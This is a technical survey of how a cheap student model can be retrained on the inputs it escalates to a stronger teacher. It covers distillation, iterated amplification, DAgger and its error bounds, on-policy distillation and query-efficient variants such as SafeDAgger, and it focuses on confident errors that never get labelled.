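# Retraining a student model on the inputs it escalates to a stronger system

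## How a student's escalated inputs become its next training data

A machine-learning service often pairs a small, cheap model, the *student*, with a stronger, more expensive system, the *teacher*. The student answers most inputs itself and passes the rest to the teacher, which may be a human expert, a large model or, in one strand of AI safety research, a team of copies of the student. Passing an input to the teacher is called *escalation* here and "deferral" in much of the literature.

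Each escalation produces an input paired with the teacher's answer, which the service's operators have already paid for. They can keep these pairs and train the next version of the student on them. If the training works, the new student handles some of the inputs the old one escalated, the bill falls, and the operators can repeat the process. However, the pairs cover only inputs the student escalated, so they leave out those it answered incorrectly with high confidence.

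### Distillation and amplification

Training a student to reproduce a teacher's answers is *distillation*. In its classical form, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace to work from 2015, the teacher gives a probability for every possible answer instead of a single verdict. The student then minimises

loss(x) = −Σ_a q(a | x) log p(a | x)

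where q(a | x) is the probability that the teacher gives to answer a on input x, and p(a | x) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree. Such "soft targets" carry more than a bare label does, because they show how close the runner-up came. A human expert, or a model that returns only text, permits a plainer version: the student trains on the teacher's written answer as if it were the correct one.

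The formula specifies what the student should output for a given x, but not which x to train on. Song and Zheng make this point about language models, where the usual remedy is *on-policy distillation*, in which the teacher gives guidance on text the student has written. They trace the idea to DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations that a learner's own actions lead to. Retraining on escalated inputs also takes its x from the student's own experience, but only from the inputs the student was unsure about.

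Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for training models on tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor grade reliably. It alternates between *amplification*, which combines a human and several copies of the current student into a team stronger than any single copy, and *distillation*, which trains the next student to give the team's answers in one step. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of judging a design for a transit system. One copy of the student estimates the costs, others assess how well the design serves different groups of residents, and a human weighs the results. The next student learns to produce the combined judgement directly. As the students improve, so does the team that trains the next one. The game-playing program AlphaZero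 improves in much the same way, with a search through possible moves in the role of the team. Deep Cogito's announcement of its own language models, *Cogito v1 Preview*, claims that the company trained them with IDA.

A student still has inputs to escalate because distillation is generally imperfect, as *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) explains. A model that can do small multiplications can do a large one by breaking it into smaller ones and working through the whole tree. But a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one pass, even from correct examples. In general, no model can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call.

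*Rec-Distill* (2026), an industrial study of recommendation models, found the same limit on less tidy tasks, where small students still gained from a large teacher but absorbed less of its advantage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then hurts it. In *SOD* (2026), a student of 0.6 billion parameters trained with standard on-policy distillation had lower average accuracy with a teacher of 14 billion parameters than with one of 4 billion. The reweighted method that *SOD* proposes reversed the effect.

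A small student will match its teacher on some inputs and miss on others, and longer training may not change that. The obvious response is to let the student answer where it copies the teacher well and escalate to the teacher where it doesn't. Evans and colleagues suggest this for IDA, with the amplified system as the fallback. It works only if the student can tell the two kinds of input apart.

### One round, step by step

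Suppose a shop uses a small language model that answers customers' questions and escalates some of them to a large model. One *round* consists of deploying the small model, collecting labels and retraining it.

1. A question arrives. The student produces an answer and a score for how confident it is in that answer.
2. The *escalation rule* decides what happens next. In the simplest case it compares the score with a threshold. At or above the threshold, the input is *unflagged* and the customer receives the student's answer. Below it, the input is *flagged* and goes to the teacher.
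3. The teacher answers the flagged question, and the customer receives that answer.
4. The system stores the question together with the teacher's answer in the *aggregated dataset*, which pools the labelled examples from all rounds so far.
5. At the end of the round the operators retrain the student on this dataset and put the new version in the old one's place.

The first two steps are studied as *selective classification*, which concerns models that may decline to answer. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe such a system as a classifier m, a confidence function g and a threshold τ. The system outputs m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise rejects x. The fraction of inputs it answers is its *coverage*. Another escalation rule, used in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*,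 is to run several predictors and ask a human whenever they disagree.

Retraining can change which inputs the student escalates even if the threshold stays at 0.9, because the retrained student scores inputs differently. A question that scored 0.7 last month, and was escalated, may score 0.95 now, so the student answers it alone. Retraining is meant to achieve this when the student's answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, the error goes unnoticed because the question is no longer escalated.

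Operators can set a new threshold for each student. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a procedure that uses a labelled sample to choose a selection rule. The rule answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target, with a stated probability. But this kind of guarantee applies to only one predictor. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that it depends on the configuration that was calibrated and on how the sample was obtained. It also gives the rule of thumb that if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim of under 1 per cent, the shop would need to check about 300 answered questions and find them all correct, then do the same for the next student.

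The aggregated dataset cannot be used to set the escalation threshold, because that requires evidence about questions the current student answers alone, and the dataset holds questions that earlier students escalated. The current student would now answer some of those questions alone, but it has trained on them, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other questions it doesn't escalate.

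### Four cases, two of them labelled

For any input, the student's own answer is either right or wrong, and the rule either flags the input or doesn't. "Right" means actually correct. The teacher's answer is usually a good proxy for this, but it can be wrong.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | The teacher confirms the answer, and the system stores a label | The teacher corrects the answer, and the system stores a label |
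| **Unflagged** | The right answer goes out, with no label | The wrong answer goes out, with no label |

The teacher labels only the inputs that the student escalates. When the student's own answer was right, the teacher's label can still train the next student to be more confident on similar inputs and stop escalating them. When the student's answer was wrong, the label serves the loop's main purpose, which is to train the next student to correct the mistake.

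The teacher returns nothing for inputs in the bottom row. A *blind spot* is a group of similar inputs that the student gets wrong and does not flag, so it lies wholly in the bottom right cell. Suppose the shop's student has wrongly learned that customers can return gift cards for cash. It gives a fluent, confident, false answer to every question about returning a gift card. None of these questions reaches the teacher, and no correction enters the dataset. The student also answers thousands of questions about opening hours just as confidently, but correctly. Unless a customer complains, the operators see no difference between the two groups.

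Their own statistics may even mislead them. They can easily count how often the teacher overruled the student, but that count covers only the top row. It may fall with every round, and it would fall in the same way if the gift-card answers stayed wrong forever.

The loop collects no labels for blind spots like the gift-card questions, so it doesn't target them, but it may still correct them. The same weights produce all of the student's answers, so training on flagged questions also affects its answers to unlabelled ones. Corrected answers about vouchers might fix the gift-card answers too. They might instead lower the student's confidence on gift cards until the rule flags those questions and the teacher corrects them. Or the student might become more confident in its mistake.

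### What the amplification literature says

IDA repeatedly trains a student to learn from a stronger system, but its general outline doesn't include escalation. In each round, the human and the current model together form the overseer, and a new model learns to reproduce the overseer's results and then replaces the current one. The outline doesn't specify how to combine the human and the model or how to train the new model. Its main requirement is that both steps preserve the human's intentions as capability grows.

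In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the amplified system answers every question drawn from a fixed distribution D, whatever the student would have said and however confidently. This is the main difference from the escalation loop, where the stronger system answers only the questions the student escalates. The student, X, then trains on the resulting question-answer pairs. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits up questions and combines the answers, and this model does most of the labelling. X uses each pair about ten times before the system discards it, so new pairs replace old ones and the dataset doesn't keep growing.

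On five algorithmic tasks, including finding shortest paths in a graph, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. As Christiano and colleagues stress, these were toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the human. More important here, the set-up contains no unflagged inputs. If X is confidently wrong on some kind of question, D keeps producing such questions and the amplified system keeps labelling them. Each pair requires a run of the amplified system, which takes 3 to 10 calls to each of the two models.

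The distribution of training questions, D, "determines how the model will allocate its capacity", so the designer must choose it with care. When a student retrains on its escalations, the escalation rule determines D. A student with little spare capacity will then use it on inputs it was previously unsure about.

Evans and colleagues come closest to the loop. The third project they suggest is on *adaptive computation*, which means spending more computation on some inputs than on others. A fast process calls the model once, and a slow, amplified process calls it up to n times. The algorithm always runs the fast process and must decide whether to run the slow one as well. They suggest training this decision directly, by running both processes on every problem during training. Alternatively, the algorithm could use a *calibrated* model, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right,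 and run the slow process when confidence is low.

The two suggestions affect blind spots very differently. Running both processes on every input labels every input, but at full cost. The confidence rule saves money but creates the loop described above if its labels feed the next round. Calibration protects only partly against this because it describes average accuracy. When a calibrated student is 95 per cent sure, it is wrong one time in twenty, and those errors could all concern gift cards.

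To save work during training, the same project proposes skipping amplification on any type of problem where the distilled model makes no mistakes. This seems sensible, but the model's accuracy is still in doubt, and without labels for that type of problem, the trainers can establish it only by trusting the model's confidence. Evans and colleagues do not pursue this point. Their document presents research proposals and reports no experiments on them.

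Christiano had raised a closely related worry in a post, *active learning for opaque predictors*. A system may keep making bad predictions in situations it seldom or never explores, because those errors are "never or only very rarely corrected". He thought this more fundamental than the danger of a few catastrophic mistakes. A companion post, *(An open theoretical question relevant to AI control.)*, poses the problem of choosing which question a human should label when a predictor answers 100,000 questions a day, the human has time to label only one, and a single bad answer makes the whole day a failure.

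Christiano assumes that the predictor's total loss on labelled questions will exceed a good-enough predictor's by at most 10 bits, and that a bad day involves at least 1 bit of excess loss across the day's questions. If the human labels a question at random, the label adds on average 1/100,000 of a bit of excess loss on each bad day, so the predictor can have a million bad days before it reaches the 10-bit limit. He doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about a thousand bad days, and wrote that none of the standard criteria for choosing what to label seemed to work in the worst case. In a harder version, each question breaks up into subquestions, as it does under amplification, and one bad answer low in the tree can spoil the answer at the top. He thought that this version would be a real challenge to his scheme if it has no solution.

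That is a problem of choosing labels well, with a worst-case guarantee. No work in this group analyses the loop in which a student uses its confidence to choose which labels it gets and then retrains on them.

### The quantity that has to fall

Two error rates are easy to confuse here. *Selective risk* is the share of wrong answers among the inputs that the student answers alone. Traub and colleagues set beside it what they call *generalized risk*, the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, or in their phrase the risk of a "silent" failure. With N inputs and an error counted as 1, it is

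generalized risk = (1/N) × (number of inputs with m(x) wrong and g(x) ≥ τ)

Suppose the shop's student receives 1,000 questions, escalates 200, and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong. Its selective risk is 40/800, or 5 per cent, and its generalized risk is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. After retraining, it escalates only 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 45 of the other 900 wrong. The cost of using the teacher has halved and selective risk is still 5 per cent, but generalized risk has risen to 4.5 per cent because five more customers received a wrong answer that nobody checked.

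The rate of unflagged errors can also fall simply because the escalation threshold rises. If the threshold is high enough, the student escalates everything, which eliminates silent failures but also any savings. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage, the share of inputs the student answers itself, fixed across successive students and measures whether the share of all inputs that the student gets wrong without flagging falls from round to round.

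## Dataset aggregation: labelling the inputs the learner meets

Roboticists retrained student models on the inputs those models met in use well before the practice reached language models. The best-known method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Like the escalation loop, DAgger retrains the student on the teacher's labels from all rounds so far, but its teacher labels inputs whether or not the student is unsure about them.

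### How one mistake leads to the next

DAgger is a method of *imitation learning*, in which a student (the "learner" in that literature) copies the actions of a teacher (the "expert"). At each step the student observes a *state*, such as the current image in a driving game, and chooses an action using a rule called its *policy*. The simplest training method, *behaviour cloning*, records the teacher at work and then trains the student to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state.

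But the recordings contain only states that the teacher reached. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings include few examples of steering back from the edge. A student that makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge enters states it never trained on. It is more likely to make a second mistake there, which takes it further from the states it trained on.

Earlier work by Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage from such *compounding errors*:

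J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here π is the student's policy and π\* the teacher's. J is the expected total cost of a T-step task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100. A 100-step task can't cost more than 100 anyway, so a student that agrees with the teacher 99 per cent of the time on recorded data might still fail at almost every step in use without exceeding the bound.

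This is a worst case, but quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a student predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses each output to predict the next. Its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 29 for the same T and ε. The formula fits a sequence in which one slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip makes them right again. If the student's mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would make one on average.

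The limit is much lower for a student with a small error rate on the states that it visits itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

In this version ε is an average over the student's own states, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, uTε is 1. The proof starts with the teacher in control throughout, then replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u, and only when the student's action differs from the teacher's.

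The improvement depends on u, which stays small however long the task is if the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. An error rate of 1 per cent is also harder to reach on the student's own states than on the teacher's, because the student's states include those that follow its mistakes.

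### The algorithm

DAgger collects training data from the student's own states, as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any student policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π\* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step the teacher acts with probability β_i, and otherwise the student acts.
3. Run this mixed policy on tasks of T steps and record every state it visits.
4. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states, and store the states and actions as D_i.
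5. Add D_i to D.
6. Train the next student, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D, and go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever student does best on validation tasks.

Operators usually set β₁ = 1, which makes the first round ordinary behaviour cloning. They can then reduce β gradually, for example by half each round, or set it straight to 0. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to 0. A gradual decline can be useful because early students make many mistakes, which lead them to states that better students will never reach.

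The mixing probability β determines whether the student or the teacher acts. Whatever the value of β, the teacher labels every visited state in step 4, including those where the student acted and was confident. But in the escalation loop, the student's confidence determines both who answers and which inputs get labelled.

In DAgger, the teacher labels every step of every run, so a student that confidently steers towards a wall gets a correction at each step. The teacher can correct confident mistakes as long as the student's runs keep reaching the states where it makes them. Later variants of DAgger reduce the labelling by querying the teacher only in some states, but the student's own judgement then helps determine which states are labelled.

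### No regret

Each retraining changes the student's behaviour and therefore the states it visits next, so the student is always training on data from its predecessors. Ross and colleagues deal with this by using *online learning*, the theory of repeated decisions whose losses may change from round to round. Let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss that policy π would have on the states visited in round i. A training method has *no regret* if the following gap shrinks to 0 as the number of rounds N grows:

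(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π)

The first term is the average loss of the successive policies, each measured on the states from its own round. The second, which Ross and colleagues call ε_N, is the loss of the best single policy in hindsight on the states from all rounds. Retraining on all the data so far has no regret if the loss is *strongly convex*, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

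The guarantee for DAgger follows in two steps. The average loss of the successive students approaches ε_N, and the best student in the sequence does at least as well as the average. In Theorem 3.1, N must grow roughly in proportion to T, β must shrink exponentially, and each round must supply unlimited data. Then at least one student π̂ in the sequence satisfies

average loss of π̂ on its own states ≤ ε_N + O(1/T)

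where O(1/T) is a term that shrinks as tasks get longer. Theorem 3.2 combines this with the earlier bound. After roughly uT rounds, some student satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. With only a few runs per round, a similar guarantee holds with high probability, but the number of rounds it requires grows as T² in Theorem 3.1's case. The successful student need not be the last one, which is why the algorithm ends with a validation test. The theorems also don't transfer directly to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights.

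For a small student, the important quantity is ε_N, the lowest average error that any model of its type could achieve on the pooled states. If some such model copies the teacher perfectly, ε_N is 0 and the student's extra cost stays below a constant. If the best small model disagrees with the teacher in 5 per cent of the states, then with T = 100 and u = 1, uTε_N is 5, and further rounds won't remove it unless they change the mix of states. DAgger gets the student to use its limited capacity on the states it meets, but doesn't increase that capacity.

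Because ε_N is an average, the bound also holds when all the remaining errors fall in one kind of state. The student would then receive correct labels for that kind of state in every round and still make those errors, because fixing them would cause more errors elsewhere than it removed.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space. The student was a linear model that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled states.

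Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because most of the human's laps were alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. SMILe, an earlier iterative method that chooses at random among the policies from successive rounds, produced a student that still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's student almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

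The teacher for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the result of each move. Its students received only features of the screen. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's students travelled 3,030 units on average when β halved every round and 2,980 when β dropped to 0 after the first round.

The cloned student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's students got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states and later students learned to escape. Ross and colleagues suggest that the slower decline in β helped because a stuck student produces many near-identical examples, and an occasional move by the planner frees Mario, which makes the examples more varied.

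The reading task used about 6,600 handwritten words. A model that read each letter separately got 82 per cent of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised accuracy to 83.6 per cent when the model trained with correct previous letters, and to 85.5 per cent when DAgger trained it with its own guesses in their place. The gain was small, and another method, SEARN, did about as well. In this task the model's earlier output is only a small part of its next input, so a mistake is less likely to cause others.

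### When a question-answering student drifts

The shop's student from the previous section answers questions from different customers, and its answers don't change what the next customer asks. Each question is therefore a one-step task. With T = 1, the quadratic bound reduces to ε and there is no drift to correct, so DAgger loses its distinctive benefit. Its rule of labelling everything would still catch the gift-card errors.

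Drift returns when the student carries out a task in several steps. Suppose it looks up an order, checks the returns policy and then issues a refund. If it looks up the wrong order, everything it reads afterwards is wrong too. The same can happen in amplification if the student splits up the questions, because a poor split produces strange subquestions that would never appear if the teacher split them.

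In these tasks, the student may escalate only after the step where it made its mistake. For example, it may look up the wrong order with full confidence and become unsure only two steps later, when the details don't match the customer's story. The teacher then labels the step where the student escalated but not the wrong lookup, whereas DAgger's teacher would label both.

### On-policy distillation

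A language model can also drift away from the texts it trained on within a single answer. It writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the student trains only on the teacher's texts, it never learns how to continue from its own mistakes.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat this as imitation learning with a teacher on call. At each training step, their method does one of two things. With probability λ, the student writes an answer y to a prompt x. Otherwise, the method takes an existing answer from a fixed dataset. The teacher then gives its probabilities for every next token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss is

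(1/L) Σ_n D( p_T(· | y_<n, x) ‖ p_S(· | y_<n, x) )

where L is the length of the answer, y_<n is the text before token n, and D measures the difference between the teacher's distribution p_T and the student's p_S. The value of λ determines how often the student's own text supplies the states, much as 1 − β does in DAgger. Unlike DAgger, the method has the student write fresh answers instead of pooling old ones.

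The choice of divergence D matters when the student is too small to match the teacher. Forward KL divergence, a common choice, pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, so a small student may give too much probability to text the teacher would rarely produce. Reverse KL divergence makes the student concentrate on text to which the teacher gives high probability, but its answers are less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

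The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, training on the students' own text produced 2.1 times the improvement of the standard distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. All the students had first trained on correct answers, because the method needs a student whose text is good enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

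The method has since spread beyond short texts, and Song and Zheng list versions for models that handle images and for agents that use tools. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) use the original algorithm to train agents that fix software bugs. An agent might search files, edit code and run tests over many turns. At each turn, either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The teacher supplies a label at every turn, even when the student acts.

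In Li and colleagues' comparison, a student of 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. That was 3.9 points more than with on-policy distillation, the best of the other training methods. A student of 8 billion parameters solved 29.8 per cent, a lead of 3.6 points. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the leads were only one and three tasks. They argue that a weak student working alone soon goes wrong, leaving the teacher to label hopeless attempts, and that more attempts stay on course when the teacher takes some of the turns.

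Both methods label the student's confident steps as well as its doubtful ones, but only within the tasks used for training. If the shop applied on-policy distillation only to escalated questions, the teacher would score every token of the student's attempts at those questions, but it would not score the student's answers about gift cards, because the student does not escalate those questions.

### When plain imitation does as well

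The case for DAgger rests partly on the claim that behaviour cloning suffers from quadratic growth in errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of this gap comes from the way earlier work analysed cloning. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the teacher's action. Language models already train on this loss. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

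J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J now stands for reward instead of cost, R is the largest total reward a task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn, and n is the number of recorded demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If a task earns one point for success at the end, R is 1 and a longer task is no harder to imitate, unless it requires a larger class of policies. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the growth is linear.

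The proof considers the probability that the student departs from the teacher at least once during a whole task, rather than at each step. Until the first departure, both would be in the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting, and drift can't increase it. The student loses at most R if it departs. With the logarithmic loss, the probability of a departure falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the task.

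Foster and colleagues also construct a two-state, two-action problem in which no method can beat linear growth, even if it can question the teacher at will and mistakes are easy to repair. So interaction can't improve on their bound for every class of policies. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) calls the result surprising, since DAgger and related methods had better guarantees than cloning with other losses. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned student's shortfall stayed roughly level or fell as tasks grew from 50 to 500 steps.

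All of this assumes that the task is *realizable*, meaning that some policy in the student's class copies the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this by giving student and teacher the same network architecture. An escalation loop usually lacks this advantage, because its student is cheaper than its teacher by design. When the student can't match the teacher, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound for learning from recordings alone:

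shortfall ≲ min_π D_H(P^π, P^π\*) + √(log(|Π|/δ) / n)

More demonstrations shrink the second term but not the first, which measures how far the best available student's distribution over entire tasks is from the teacher's. Small mismatches at each step add up in this measure, so on a long task the bound can be useless even for a student that is nearly right everywhere.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that interaction could still help, and describe a two-step task to show how. The teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake there is easy to repair at the second step. A student that learns from recordings has to master the pattern, while one that can question the teacher can get the first step wrong and learn the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, but *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that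 many practical studies report a benefit from interaction.

Some researchers have defended interaction without disputing the theorem. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) analyses a version of DAgger in which the teacher labels every state in a run. This version needs no more data than cloning, even when mistakes can't be repaired. The version that Foster and colleagues analysed has a weaker guarantee.

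Block, who co-wrote the original challenge, later helped to find a setting where interaction makes a large difference. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher that acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts from some noise distribution. The amount of data a student needs to match the teacher's correct behaviour over T steps can grow as (1 − η)^(−T) if the student learns from recordings. At T = 100, this factor is about 2.7 for 1 per cent noise and about 38,000 for 10 per cent. With 10 per cent noise, a recording of 100 steps is seldom free of errors, so the student rarely sees what to do late in a task that has gone well. A student that can question the teacher can reach those late steps through its own actions and ask what to do there, and its data requirement grows at most as T².

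Interaction alone was not enough in their experiments. The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with the working written out. The teacher had a 20 per cent chance of error at each token, and after an error all its remaining tokens were random. Both cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing under these conditions. A variant called NAIL, in which the student always writes its most probable token while collecting data, reached perfect accuracy.

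Sriraman and colleagues tested the methods on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the ordinary teacher, a larger model than the student, every interactive method clearly beat cloning. When they made the teacher so random that it solved none of the problems, only one form of NAIL learned anything useful.

Foster co-wrote a reply about students that are too small to copy their teacher. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a student may still match the teacher's results if it can question the teacher about the situations it reaches itself. The student needs to be able to represent only the teacher's *value function*, which gives the total reward to expect after each action if the teacher carries on from there. This can be much simpler than the teacher's policy. For example, if the teacher chooses between two equally good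 routes by a complicated rule, the student can ignore the rule and take either route. The paper also proves that recordings alone don't allow this shortcut in general.

The OVI algorithm learns the steps of a task in order, so that the states at each step come from the policy it has already learned for the earlier ones. In simulated control tasks where the student's network was smaller than the teacher's, OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that learns from recordings, and its lead was largest for the smallest students. DAgger queries the teacher too, so its weaker results suggest that a small student gains most when it also stops trying to copy every choice the teacher makes. However, the theoretical guarantee requires an impractical number of labels, which grows as T⁵ for a task of T steps. For 100 steps, T⁵ is ten billion, before other factors are included.

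## Learners that ask for labels only on some inputs

DAgger needs the teacher's action in every state the student visits. A program can supply this easily, but a human driver has to show, frame by frame, how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to them. Zhang and Cho point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017) that people steer badly without feedback and soon tire. Many later versions of DAgger therefore collect labels in only some states. In most, an automatic rule determines when to call the teacher, as in the escalation loop. In others, a human watches the student and takes over when it goes wrong.

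### Predicting the student's mistakes

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, adds a second model called the *safety classifier*. It uses the student network's internal response to the current camera image to predict whether the student would steer differently from the teacher. A state counts as unsafe if the difference exceeds a threshold τ. Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025, so about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe.

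1. Let the teacher drive, and store the states and its actions as D₀. Collect a second set, D_safe, in the same way.
2. Train the first student, π₀, on D₀. Train the first classifier, c₀, to recognise that student's errors on D₀ and D_safe.
3. In round i, let the previous student drive while the previous classifier rates each state. Whenever the rating is "unsafe", give the teacher control until the rating changes.
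4. Discard every state that the classifier rated safe. Label the rest with the teacher's actions.
5. Add these labelled states to the aggregated dataset to form D_i.
6. Train the next student, π_i, on D_i.
7. Train the next classifier, c_i, to recognise the errors of π_i on D_i and D_safe. Go back to step 3.
8. After the last round, keep the student and its classifier.

This is the escalation loop with a separate classifier, and step 4 creates the same gap in the labels. The gap also affects the classifier, which is trained on states that the teacher reached and states that earlier classifiers flagged. If the classifier wrongly rates a state safe, step 4 discards that state, so the next classifier isn't trained on it.

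Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The teacher was a program that had the exact positions of the other cars, while the student received only a camera image. SafeDAgger collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 flagged states over three rounds. DAgger's student trained on the same numbers of examples, but they were drawn at random from up to 390,000 labelled states per round, so DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries in a round.

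After three rounds, SafeDAgger's student had perfect scores for laps completed and damage, and it had improved much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's examples were drawn at random, so training on the flagged states seems to have helped more than training on the same number of random ones. However, the comparison isn't clean because the teacher took over in dangerous states only in SafeDAgger's runs, so the two methods took their examples from different driving.

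The classifier called the teacher less often with each round. That trend alone, like the shop's count of overruled answers, would be little evidence about confident mistakes. But Zhang and Cho also had each student drive the test tracks with no teacher to call, so a serious confident mistake could show up as a crash.

### Disagreement between models

A learner can also find doubtful states by training several networks (an *ensemble*) on the same data and comparing their actions. The networks usually agree where they have had many examples and disagree elsewhere. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda et al., 2024) describes EnsembleDAgger as giving the teacher control when the ensemble's actions vary too much or when its action is too far from the teacher's. The second test would catch a mistake that all the networks agree on, but it needs the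 teacher's action at every step, so it saves no queries.

LazyDAgger replaces that test with a trained predictor, much like SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for ending the teacher's turn than for starting it, which prevents rapid switching between student and teacher. ThriftyDAgger calls the teacher when an ensemble disagrees or when the student's estimated chance of completing the task is low.

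*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses disagreement only to choose which states the teacher labels, and the student drives for the whole run. After the run, the algorithm passes each visited state through the student's network M times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time (*dropout*), and measures disagreement as the variance of the M resulting actions. The teacher labels the α per cent of states with the highest variance, rather than all states above a fixed threshold. The next student trains on these labels and all earlier ones.

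They compared this with labelling the same share of states at random. The first task was Car Racing, in which the student steers from an image of the track. Each method had ten rounds, and Haridas and colleagues repeated each setting five times. Their table gives the percentage of trials that led to a successful lap:

| Share of states labelled | Disagreement, M = 10 | Disagreement, M = 25 | Random choice |
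|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 per cent | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 per cent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 40 per cent of states labelled, choosing them at random worked as well as choosing them by disagreement, perhaps because consecutive frames are so alike that skipping some loses little. At 20 per cent, disagreement did better. Haridas and colleagues give a p-value below 0.003 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test on 10 successes in 10 against 2 in 5 gives about 0.02. They write that random choice never succeeded at 10 per cent, but the table conflicts with this. Two of its entries may have been swapped.

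On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, DADAgger performed about as well as DAgger with as little as a tenth of the queries, though neither matched the teacher. In discussing this task, Haridas and colleagues give no figures for choosing inputs at random. The result therefore shows that DAgger asked for far more labels than the task required, but not whether choosing inputs by disagreement is better than choosing them at random.

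Some of the savings in these methods may also come from retraining more often. *Improving Imitation Learning through Efficient Expert Querying* (Hanczor, 2018) argues that labels on an early student's states soon lose their value because later students visit different states. Its method therefore labels only a few states before each retraining. One version picks those states at random, which separates the benefit of frequent retraining from that of choosing states well.

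### Unfamiliar states

RND-DAgger, the method that Biré and colleagues propose, ignores the student's actions and asks only whether the current state resembles the training data. It uses two further networks. The first, f_targ, has random weights that never change. The second, f_pred, learns to reproduce the first network's output on states in the aggregated dataset. Their disagreement on a state s,

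m(s) = ‖f_targ(s) − f_pred(s)‖²

is small for familiar kinds of state and tends to be large for new ones. The teacher takes over when m(s) exceeds a threshold λ, which in these experiments was twice the average of m over the training data. The student gets control back only after m has stayed below λ for a set number of steps. The algorithm stores the states in which the teacher drove, then retrains both the student and f_pred.

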